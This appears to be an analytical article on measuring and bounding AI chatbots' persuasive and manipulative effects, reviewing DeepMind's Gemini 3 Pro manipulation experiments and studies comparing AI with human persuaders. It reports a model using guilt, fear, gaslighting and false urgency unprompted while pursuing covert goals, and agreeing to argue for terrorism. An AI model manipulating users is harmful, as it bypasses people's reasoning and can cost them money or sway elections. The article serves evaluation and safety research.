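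An upper bound on the total effect is not an upper bound on manipulation's effect if R is negative. If a chatbot's poor arguments move people 2 points away from its position, manipulation could have contributed almost 5 points to a total just under 3. The bound can also miss manipulation that stops people from changing their minds. Suppose a chatbot frightens an investor into staying in a bad fund that she would leave if she saw the facts. If the comparison group receives accurate information, its members leave the fund, and the difference appears in the results. If the comparison group receives nothing, its members stay too, and the measured effect is zero. No bound on efficacy can exclude process harm, because people can object to a chatbot's attempts to gaslight them even when the attempts fail.

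The reverse inference, that a chatbot exceeding the margin has manipulated people, is much weaker. In the UK studies, models told to present facts and evidence were among the most persuasive. A strict limit on all persuasion would therefore penalise a chatbot for explaining things well, and a developer could pass the test by making its chatbot worse at explaining things.

Researchers can get closer to M by comparing two AI persuaders with the same aim and instructing only one to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues gave two agents the same hidden aim and gave one of them a list of psychological tactics, but their sample was too small to show much. Google DeepMind made a similar comparison in experiments with many more people.

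### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in 2025.

Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they stated a preference between two invented food supplements, typically a stronger one with side effects and a gentler one that worked slowly.

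The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to three groups of roughly equal size. Participants in two groups each had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning the person's support for the policy. In the *explicit steering* group, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the *non-explicit steering* group, they gave it the goal without mentioning such techniques and told it not to deceive people or make up information. The third group had no contact with an AI system and instead turned over on-screen cards with short arguments about the policy, analysts' opinions of the funds or reviews of the supplements.

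Afterwards everyone gave a second rating, from which the researchers derived two outcomes. People who had started on the opposite side from the model or the cards *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who had started on the same side, or exactly at 50, *strengthened* their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80.

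Two further outcomes concerned behaviour. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. For the second, participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy or give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. Participants believed they were spending real money, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, as the researchers explained at the end.

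The table gives the share of people in each group who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped view | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
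| Finance: flipped view | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped view | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: spent bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where it increased both belief outcomes by 25 to 32 percentage points over the cards. In health it did little, and with non-explicit steering it strengthened views significantly less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics made the conversations dull. Participants in the health group rated the chatbot's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

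### Upper bounds for the null results

With explicit steering, seven of the twelve outcomes differed significantly from the flip cards after the team corrected for multiple tests, and the other five were null results. Akbulut and colleagues report all the comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Odds ratios are awkward for setting limits because the same ratio can correspond to different changes in how many people act. With non-explicit steering, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both petitions and donations, but signing was common and donating was rare, so it corresponds to 5.2 extra signatures and only 2.5 extra donations per hundred people.

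Anyone can convert the results into percentage points from the counts in the paper's appendix. The differences and bounds that follow come from this arithmetic and are not the authors' own figures. In the health studies, 117 of 1,059 people with explicit steering gave up bonus money for a supplement (11.0%), as did 102 of 1,051 people who saw the cards (9.7%). The difference is 1.3 percentage points. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people,

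standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

which here is 1.33 percentage points. The 95% upper bound is therefore

1.34 + 1.645 × 1.33 = 3.5 percentage points.

The same calculation for all five null results gives the following.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Flip cards | Difference (points) | 95% upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: spent bonus | 117 of 1,059 | 102 of 1,051 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
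| Health: asked for advice | 227 of 1,059 | 214 of 1,051 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Health: strengthened view | 333 of 567 | 315 of 546 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Policy: donated | 175 of 1,193 | 147 of 1,218 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Finance: asked for advice | 225 of 1,144 | 173 of 1,020 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

These bounds are fairly low in percentage points, but some of the outcomes are rare. Adding 3.5 points to 9.7% would mean that the model persuaded over a third more people to spend money than the cards did. For donations, adding 4.9 points to 12.1% would be about a 40% increase. Whether increases this large are acceptable depends on the margin, which nobody set in advance.

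The 95% confidence level also applies to each bound separately. To give 95% confidence that all five bounds hold together, the Bonferroni correction sets each one 2.33 standard errors above its estimate. This raises the bound for health spending to 4.4 points and the bound for donations to 5.8.

The donation result is a poor basis for reassurance. The published p-value of 0.116 is corrected for multiple tests, and the uncorrected value is about 0.06. The non-explicit group donated at almost the same rate as the explicit group (174 of 1,192). With the two AI groups combined, 14.6% of people donated after talking to the model, compared with 12.1% after seeing the cards, and the uncorrected p-value is about 0.03. This grouping is post hoc, so it doesn't prove that the model increased donations, but it makes a real increase of 2 or 3 percentage points more plausible than no increase.

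The health spending result has a different weakness. Its outcome counts everyone who gave up any of their bonus for the supplement they had *chosen*, which need not be the one the model promoted. A model could switch every buyer from the gentle supplement to the one with side effects without changing the number of buyers. Something like this may have happened on a small scale, because explicit steering raised the share of people who flipped to the promoted supplement from 46% to 55%. The outcome also counts someone who gave up a fifth of the bonus the same as someone who gave up all of it. So the bound of 3.5 points limits how many additional people the model induced to spend something, but we can infer little from it about what they bought or how much they spent.

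### The flip cards were one-sided too

The cards were themselves biased. In the health studies, each participant saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other, and the finance cards worked the same way. In the policy studies, all the cards argued for one side. The upper bounds therefore limit how much more the model influences people than biased static material does. They do not limit its total influence, which also includes whatever influence it shares with the cards.

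The cards may have had a lot of influence. In the health studies, 46% of those who began on the opposite side switched after reading the cards. Some of them would have crossed the midpoint through ordinary drift, but without a group that saw nothing, the data can't separate drift from the effect of the cards. If the cards raised the share of people who bought a supplement by a hypothetical 4 percentage points over no information, a bound of 3.5 points on the excess would allow a total effect of up to 7.5 points. The experiment has no data to estimate the real effect of the cards.

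The strength of the cards also varied between domains, which distorts comparisons between them. Akbulut and colleagues found that the health cards changed beliefs significantly more often than the finance or policy cards did. The cards strengthened views in 58% of cases in health and 17% in finance. They suggest that participants found reviews by ordinary users more appealing than analysts' opinions or search results. The model's small advantage in health may therefore reflect strong cards as much as a weak model. King describes the AI as least effective at manipulating people on health topics, which is true only relative to these cards.

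One-sided cards are a sensible comparison if regulators want to know whether chatbots make matters worse, because people who don't ask a chatbot about supplements will often read reviews instead, and many reviews are biased. The cards are unsuitable for supporting a claim that the model has little influence. A developer who could choose them freely could also lower its own bound by making them more persuasive.

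### Does more manipulation mean more success?

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model classified every reply in the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Gemini 3 Pro therefore used some manipulative techniques without being told to, although it had a covert goal.

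These rates are approximate. The classifier agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but its accuracy fell to 57% on a set of difficult cases. The rates also depend on who is talking to the model. When the researchers replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a cue rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it.

More than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues under explicit steering, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that researchers should measure propensity and efficacy separately.

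The advice is sound, but part of the evidence for it is another set of null results. The published counts give these differences between explicit and non-explicit steering in the policy studies, again by arithmetic that is not in the paper:

| Policy outcome | Difference (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.1 | −3.4 to 5.6 |
| Signed petition | 1.6 | −1.7 to 4.9 |
| Donated | 0.1 | −2.3 to 2.5 |

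For flipped views, the difference is between 3 and 4 points and the upper bound is between 8 and 9. The cards flipped 31% of people and non-explicit steering flipped 46%, a gap of about 14 points. The data do not exclude an additional 8 points from manipulation, which would be more than half of that gap. The donation result is more informative, since the instruction to manipulate probably added at most 2.5 points.

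Three of the eight comparisons in finance and health showed a significant difference between the two AI groups, and explicit steering was more effective in all three. The largest difference was in health, where explicit steering flipped 55% of people and non-explicit steering flipped 41%. We don't know whether manipulative cues caused these differences, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, the only ones where they had checked the classifier. Participants in the health studies also found the model more knowledgeable and more helpful with explicit steering, so the instructions may have worked simply by making it a livelier conversation partner.

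The links between individual cues and outcomes are harder still to interpret, because the researchers did not assign the cues at random. If a model appeals to fear when someone is hard to persuade, those appeals will be correlated with failure even if they help. Researchers would have to randomise a cue to measure its effect.

So a low propensity does not imply low efficacy, and a null result on efficacy does not rule out a high propensity. Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the second point. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would agree to argue for plainly harmful acts such as terrorism or human trafficking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused. Gemini 3 Pro made the attempt about 90% of the time when set to do little reasoning before the reply, and about 25% of the time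 when set to do more. Google's assessment against the capability thresholds in its safety framework had also found a higher propensity to manipulate than in earlier models, but the company wrote that it "did not see evidence that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy".

Kowal and colleagues object that Google's error bars were so wide that its test could hardly have found such evidence. On average, the odds of a belief change were roughly twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their objection is correct, and Google's sentence would have been far more useful with an upper bound on the increase. But Kowal and colleagues also say the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive, and this conclusion depends on the same imprecise estimates, which are weak evidence for either view. The later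 experiments with 10,101 people do not settle the question, because they compare Gemini 3 Pro with cards and not with an older model.

Kowal and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically run the efficacy experiment on the most dangerous topics. Propensity is then the only thing researchers can measure directly, and it may not carry over from one setting to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments, from negotiations to tasks in which the model acts on its own. The correlation between rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.055. The ranking in one environment therefore barely predicted the ranking in another, and a developer would need tests across many settings.

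### Averages can conceal opposite effects

The remaining choice is which population the bound covers. The 3.5-point bound for health spending applies to the average over crowd workers in three countries, and it need not hold in each country. The health studies had 838 Indian participants, or about 280 per group. If the estimate and spending rates in India matched the pooled ones, the upper bound for India alone would be about 5.6 points. Indian participants spent more readily than others, which would raise the bound further.

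Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between countries (22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US were significant) and warn that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another. The warning is reasonable, but this test cannot establish it, because it compares how often people in each country showed an outcome, with the experimental groups combined. If Indians were more willing to buy supplements whatever they had read, the countries would differ on this test even if the model had the same effect everywhere. To show that the *effect* differs, researchers would have to calculate the gap between the AI group and the card group in each country and then compare the gaps.

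A more serious problem arises when an AI system pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose 5,000 people talk to a chatbot that recommends a risky fund, and 5,000 others have no conversation. Afterwards everyone states what percentage of their savings they would put into the fund, and the answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of each group have never invested before, and the other half are experienced investors. Among the people who talk to the chatbot, the first-time investors are impressed and raise their share by 6 points, while the experienced investors recognise a sales pitch and lower theirs by 6 points.

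| | Average effect (points) | Standard error | 95% upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| New investors | +6 | 0.57 | 6.9 |
| Experienced investors | −6 | 0.57 | −5.1 |

The chatbot passes easily with a margin of 1 point, and even a two-sided equivalence test would find the average effect negligible. Both results are correct, because the average effect is zero. But the people who most need protection are those the chatbot influences, and the experienced investors' scepticism doesn't protect them. A larger study would only tighten the bound on the average.

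Sometimes the spread of the answers is a warning sign. In this example, the chatbot pulls the two halves of its group apart, which raises that group's standard deviation from 20 to about 20.9, while the comparison group's stays at 20. With 5,000 people in each group, that difference is about three standard errors, large enough to detect. The check is unreliable, though, because answers near the end of a scale have little room to spread, and a chatbot could also reduce the spread by moving the most extreme people towards the middle.

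A better precaution is to name the important subgroups before the experiment and require the upper bound to be below the margin in each of them. This needs no correction for multiple tests because every subgroup has to pass, as with the two halves of an equivalence test. It does require a larger sample, since a subgroup with a tenth of the participants has a standard error more than three times that of the whole sample.

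If a chatbot shifts 2% of its users by 30 points and no one else, the average effect is 0.6 points, and the chatbot would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point in a large study. Researchers can't observe individual effects directly, because each participant either talks to the chatbot or does not, and nobody can see what the same person would have answered in the other group. Researchers can bound the effect within a subgroup, but only if they have thought of that subgroup and can recruit it. If the 2% are people in a mental health crisis or with dementia, few of them will be on a crowd-working platform, and a sample recruited there may include none of them.

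## Choosing the largest acceptable effect

A researcher who shows that a chatbot's effect is below 3 points still needs to justify 3 points as the margin, the largest acceptable effect. Every way of choosing a margin rests on premises that a reader may reject. Some common justifications start from the harm an effect would do, while others start from a convention or a sample size and have little to do with harm.

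### Conventional effect sizes

Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the ratings and call the result Cohen's d. A d of 0.2 counts as small by a convention that Jacob Cohen introduced.

The label experiment's margin of ±3.7 points is a d of 0.15 multiplied by 24.5, the standard deviation of the pilot ratings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculate in their appendix that with 1,500 participants the test had an 89.4% chance of passing if the label had no effect. They don't explain there why a change of 3.7 points would be too small to matter.

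Using such a margin means assuming that an effect is unimportant if it is small compared with the differences between people. But how much people disagree about a policy has little to do with how much harm comes from shifting their views. With the pilot's standard deviation, a "small" d of 0.2 is 4.9 points, so a chatbot half as persuasive as the ones in the UK studies, where the average effect was 9.4 points, would count as having a small effect.

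Standardised margins also become looser when measurement is worse, because a noisier questionnaire has a larger standard deviation, so the same d corresponds to a larger effect in points. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens recommends setting margins in raw units because converting a d with the observed standard deviation biases the test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this by registering the margin in points. If they had registered only the d and converted it with the standard deviation of the post-conversation ratings (27.1), the margin would have grown to 4.1 points.

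Sample size also limits which margins are practical. With a margin of 2 points, the label experiment would have failed the equivalence test even if its estimate had been zero, because its 90% interval extended 2.02 points on either side. Researchers who can recruit only 1,500 participants therefore have a reason to prefer a margin well above 2 points, regardless of how much harm a 2-point effect would do.

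### What an earlier study could have detected

Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method, proposed in 2015, helps researchers decide whether a replication that finds little contradicts the original study. If an astronomer claims to have found a planet with a small telescope and a larger telescope shows nothing there, the claim is doubtful, even though a fainter planet might exist. Simonsohn sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication rules out an effect that large, the original study was too weak to have reliably detected whatever effect remains.

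For a comparison of two large groups, this margin is about 1.53 times the standard error of the earlier study. The two hypothetical chatbot studies in the first section, with 100 and 10,000 people per group, had standard errors of 2.8 and 0.28 points. Using them as the earlier study would give margins of 4.3 and 0.43 points, even though the chatbot and the possible harm are the same. A developer who wants a loose margin could therefore cite a small earlier study.

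A variant uses the smallest estimate that could have been significant in the earlier study, which is 1.96 times that study's standard error. This gives 5.5 and 0.55 points, so the variant has the same problem and is a little looser.

Both methods are reasonable for the question they were designed to answer. If a small study found that flattery makes chatbots more persuasive, researchers could use Simonsohn's margin in a larger study to contradict that finding. Simonsohn also showed that a repeat with 2.5 times as many participants has about an 80% chance of ruling out an effect as large as the margin if the true effect is zero, which makes it easy to plan the sample size. But a safety claim must show that any remaining effect is too small to be of practical interest, and as Lakens warns, ruling out such an effect does not show this.

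### A fraction of a known effect

Drug researchers often derive a non-inferiority margin from the benefit of the established drug. Suppose the established drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. If a new drug is easier to take, researchers might accept up to 5 more deaths per 100 patients than with the established drug, so that patients keep at least half of the benefit. This margin is justified only if earlier trials measured the established drug's benefit accurately, the benefit is as large in today's patients, and half of it is enough. Careful researchers allow for error in the earlier measurements by starting from the low end of the confidence interval for the benefit.

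The method suits questions about safeguards. A regulator might decide that a label is worthless if it removes less than a tenth of a chatbot's influence. In the label experiment, support rose by 12.6 points without a label, so the margin would be about 1.3 points, roughly a third of the registered margin.

This method suits the chatbot's own influence less well, because there is no benefit to preserve. A developer could propose accepting a chatbot with less than a tenth of the effect of a known AI persuader, but the margin would depend on which persuader the developer chose. A tenth of the average effect in the UK studies is 0.9 points, and a tenth of the effect of their most persuasive combination is 1.6 points. The margin would also rise as AI systems became more persuasive, even though the harm from a given shift in opinion would stay the same.

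Comparisons with a previous model have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer shows that each new version of its chatbot is less than 1 point more persuasive than the last. After five releases, the chatbot could have passed every test and still be almost 5 points more persuasive than the original. Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem in drug trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for testing the next. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing every version with the same reference.

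### No more persuasive than a human

A more intuitive proposal is to accept a chatbot that persuades no better than the human persuaders society already tolerates, such as political advertisers or canvassers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 direct comparisons between language models and humans, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The language models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093, p = 0.530).

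Hölbling and colleagues conclude that there is insufficient evidence of an overall difference, which is a weaker claim than "no difference". They could have made a stronger claim about the average, because the whole interval lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. That is about 2.5 points on a scale with the same standard deviation as the label experiment's pilot. An equivalence test with that margin would have passed, although nobody registered one.

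However, a developer can't cite the narrow interval around the average as evidence about its own model, because the average doesn't describe any particular AI system. The team estimated that 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. From this figure and the published sample sizes, we can estimate that the true differences between AI and human had a standard deviation of about 0.1. In a new comparison of the same kind, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.25 standard deviations, or from about 5 points in favour of the human to 6 in favour of the AI.

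Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. Together, these factors accounted for 82% of it. But the analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 data points, and they warn that it may be overfitted, meaning it may describe the noise in these results. The estimated advantage of conversations over single messages was 0.05 standard deviations when they examined this factor alone and 0.49 in the combined analysis.

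The evidence was also already ageing, since the team's search ended in May 2025 and some of the studies used GPT-3. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertisements.

Newer models gave a different result in a similar setting. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 on 12,988 people in the United States. A 30–60 second video by a human advocate raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with the models raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points and a human advertisement's was 5.9. The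 second comparison is weaker because a technical fault turned the advertisement into a blank page, so the team used a figure from the earlier study.

A human benchmark can be unstable. The advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points in the earlier study, and the team's adjustment for differences between the two samples reduced it to 5.9. If a regulator set the margin at "the effect of a political advertisement", the margin could be 5.9, 9.7 or 13.5 points, depending on the issue and the method.

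### Which humans?

The benchmark also depends on who does the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with five groups of people in text conversations about UK policies. The participants included crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

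The table gives each group's effect on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different analysis, which estimates the AI's effect separately for each study.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
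| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A margin of "no more persuasive than a human" could therefore mean anything from 4.7 to 9.7 points. The AI systems' effects were larger than all of these. Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more in donations than human canvassers did. Compared with a non-political chat, it increased the average donation to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

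The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the team forced it to write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, but under the restriction it wrote about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The difference from the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This interval is narrow enough to be good evidence of a near tie, and the result would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. However, the coached debaters moved opinion by almost 10 points, so a near tie with them doesn't show that the restricted AI is harmless.

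More fundamentally, using a human benchmark means assuming that the same effect per conversation does the same harm whether a person or an AI system causes it. The canvassers in the study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An AI system could hold that many in an afternoon, and a single operator could instruct it to argue for one side in all of them. A limit on harm must account for how many people the system reaches, which the comparison with a single human persuader leaves out.

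### Harm to individuals

Medical researchers often use patients' own reports to decide which changes matter. They give a questionnaire twice, ask each person the second time whether they feel any different, and take the average change in score among those who feel "a little" better or worse as the smallest important effect. Lakens describes how he and Farid Anvari applied this method to a common mood questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Among people who said their mood had changed a little, the average change was 0.26 points for positive mood and 0.28 for negative mood, so Lakens and Anvari suggest a threshold of about 0.3.

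Asking people in the same way whether a chatbot had changed their minds would be a poor basis for the margin, because the method assumes that people notice the changes that matter to them. That is plausible for low mood but not for manipulation. A person whom a chatbot has steered into a bad investment may sincerely report that she made up her own mind. The margin should therefore rest on something other than people's own impressions, such as money lost or treatment refused.

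A cost-benefit calculation can turn such a loss into a margin. Suppose a financial chatbot saves each user £5 in fees, and each person it steers into a harmful fund loses £500. The losses exceed the savings once it steers more than 1% of users into the fund, so the margin would be 1 percentage point. The null results in Google DeepMind's experiments had upper bounds of 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points, so experiments of that size would be far too imprecise to show that an effect is below this margin.

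Even this margin may be too generous, because the calculation offsets one person's loss against other people's savings. Someone who loses £500 gains nothing from the £5 that each of 99 other users saved. Regulators who find this unfair can limit the risk to each user, regardless of the benefits to others. In either case, the limit should apply to the share of people who suffer a loss of a specified size, because the average shift in attitude can be tiny even when a few people lose a lot.

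### Harm to an election

An effect too small to harm any individual can still matter when it reaches millions of people. Elections are a clear example because the outcome changes at a definite point.

Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000, a lead of 1 percentage point. A chatbot that favours B talks to 30% of the voters, or 300,000 people. If 5,000 of those people (1.7%) switch from A to B, the candidates tie at 500,000 votes each.

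In general, if a share e of voters talks to the chatbot and a share s of those switches from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by

2 × e × s.

The factor of 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. To keep the winner the same, s must stay below the lead divided by 2e. The table shows this limit for different leads and levels of exposure.

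| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Lead of 0.2 points | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

Here s is a net figure, so people who switch towards A cancel out people who switch towards B. If rival chatbots argue for both sides and are equally effective, the lead may hardly change. A chatbot can also persuade people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, but each changes the lead by one vote instead of two.

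The calculation assumes that every switch lasts until election day. In the UK studies, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If switches between candidates fade at the same rate and people talk to the chatbot a month before the election, the limit rises from 1.7% to about 4.2% for effects measured right after the conversation. The limit would be higher still if the conversations took place earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

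Exposure is the hardest quantity to estimate. Participants in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, but most voters would have to be reached some other way. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But it concludes that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale. A campaign that has to pay for each conversation might never reach 30% of voters, while the maker of a chatbot that people already consult about politics could reach that many at little extra cost.

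Developers also can't safely calculate their limits separately. Suppose six companies each have a chatbot that reaches a different 5% of voters. If the leading candidate were 1 point ahead, each company would calculate that its chatbot may switch the votes of up to 10% of its users. If all six chatbots favoured the same candidate and came close to that limit, together they would change the lead by almost 6 points. A regulator would have to base the margin on their combined reach.

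### From attitude points to votes

A shift of 3 points on a 0–100 scale can change much more or much less than 3% of the vote, depending on how many people are close to the point at which they would switch. If half of the voters rate a candidate at 20 and the other half at 80, a chatbot can move everyone by 3 points without changing any votes. If many voters are at 49, the same shift could change a large share of the votes.

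Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking people how they would vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this in experiments on presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. In each country, participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. They rated their preference between the candidates on a 0–100 scale and said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

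The effects in the next table are differences between people who talked to chatbots on opposite sides. For instance, the share of people who intended to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The last column is a rough calculation of s that is not in the paper.

| Election | Candidate preference (points) | Intended votes for each candidate (percentage points) | Implied s |
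|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | 4.6% |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | 3.9% |
| Poland, runoff | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 | 6.2% |

The sum of the two effects on intended votes is the difference in one candidate's lead between the two groups. If both chatbots are equally effective, each causes half of this difference compared with no persuasion. Each switch changes the lead by two votes, so s is a quarter of the sum. The assumption of equal effectiveness is only approximate. During the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4, although these changes have no control group.

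Effects on votes were between 0.6 and 1.3 times as large as the effects on candidate preference. Treating attitude points as vote shares would have been roughly right in the United States and Canada, but would have overstated the effect for Nawrocki in the first round and understated it in the runoff. The error can be far greater for attitudes to particular policies. The conversations in Chen and colleagues' study raised support for a college fee policy by 20 percentage points, but we can infer very little from that about how many Americans would change their vote for president.

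With 30% exposure and a 1-point lead, the limit on s is 1.67%. The estimates for Canada and Poland are well above it. The American estimate is below it, but a safety claim also requires the upper bound to be below the limit. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% upper bound on the American s is between 1.69% and 1.85%, depending on how strongly the two vote effects are correlated. The American result therefore also fails, though narrowly.

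These figures describe the intentions volunteers stated immediately after talking with a chatbot, so they probably overstate the effect on election day. They still show that the effect of chatbots can plausibly exceed the limit in a close election if chatbots reach enough people and most of the chatbots argue for the same side.

### Is any amount of manipulation acceptable?

Many people will object to any margin above zero because it seems to permit some manipulation. If manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning, it is wrong even when it changes one vote in a million.

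Setting the margin to zero doesn't answer the objection. Every finite experiment has some uncertainty, so a developer could show that its system's effect is below zero only if the system reliably pushed people the other way. A margin of zero would also rule out honest persuasion, because efficacy experiments usually count the effect of good arguments too.

It is better to limit both how often a chatbot tries to manipulate users (propensity) and how well it succeeds (efficacy). A chatbot that tries to make users doubt their own memory in one reply out of ten should fail the propensity limit even if no user believes it.

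The limit on propensity can't be zero in a statistical test either. If researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no manipulation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, because with a rate that high they would have found nothing only 5% of the time. But a developer can claim a rate below 0.3% and still treat every case it discovers as a fault to fix. The margin is then how much manipulation the test could have missed, and the developer doesn't have to consider that amount acceptable.

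### Fixing the margin in advance

There are many defensible ways to choose a margin, so a developer who chooses one after seeing the result can usually find one that its system passes. Suppose a study estimates that a chatbot moves opinion by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% lower and upper bounds are 1.5 and 4.5 points. Depending on the margin, these data can lead to three different verdicts.

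| Justification for the margin | Margin (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the average effect in the UK studies | 0.9 | Too large |
| A d of 0.15, as in the label experiment | 3.7 | Inconclusive |
| What a study with 100 people per group had a 33% chance of detecting | 4.3 | Inconclusive |
| The effect of ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | Passes |
| A "small" d of 0.2 | 4.9 | Passes |
| The effect of elite debaters | 8.3 | Passes |

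A developer that saw the result before choosing the margin could truthfully announce that its chatbot is less persuasive than an ordinary person. Readers would not learn that the developer had considered a margin of 3.7 points and dropped it.

Preregistration prevents this because researchers publish a time-stamped plan before collecting data, and outsiders can check whether they followed it. The plan should state the margin in raw units, along with the outcome, comparison group and time of measurement, since changing any of these afterward can have the same effect as changing the margin. It should also explain what harm the margin is meant to prevent, because registering a margin does not make it the right one.

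Registration also offers less protection when developers can test their systems privately. A company could run an internal experiment, learn that the upper bound is about 4.5 points, and then register a margin of 5 points for the public experiment. The public test would follow its plan exactly and would probably pass. To prevent this, the developer would have to disclose its earlier tests of the same system, or someone else would have to choose the margin.

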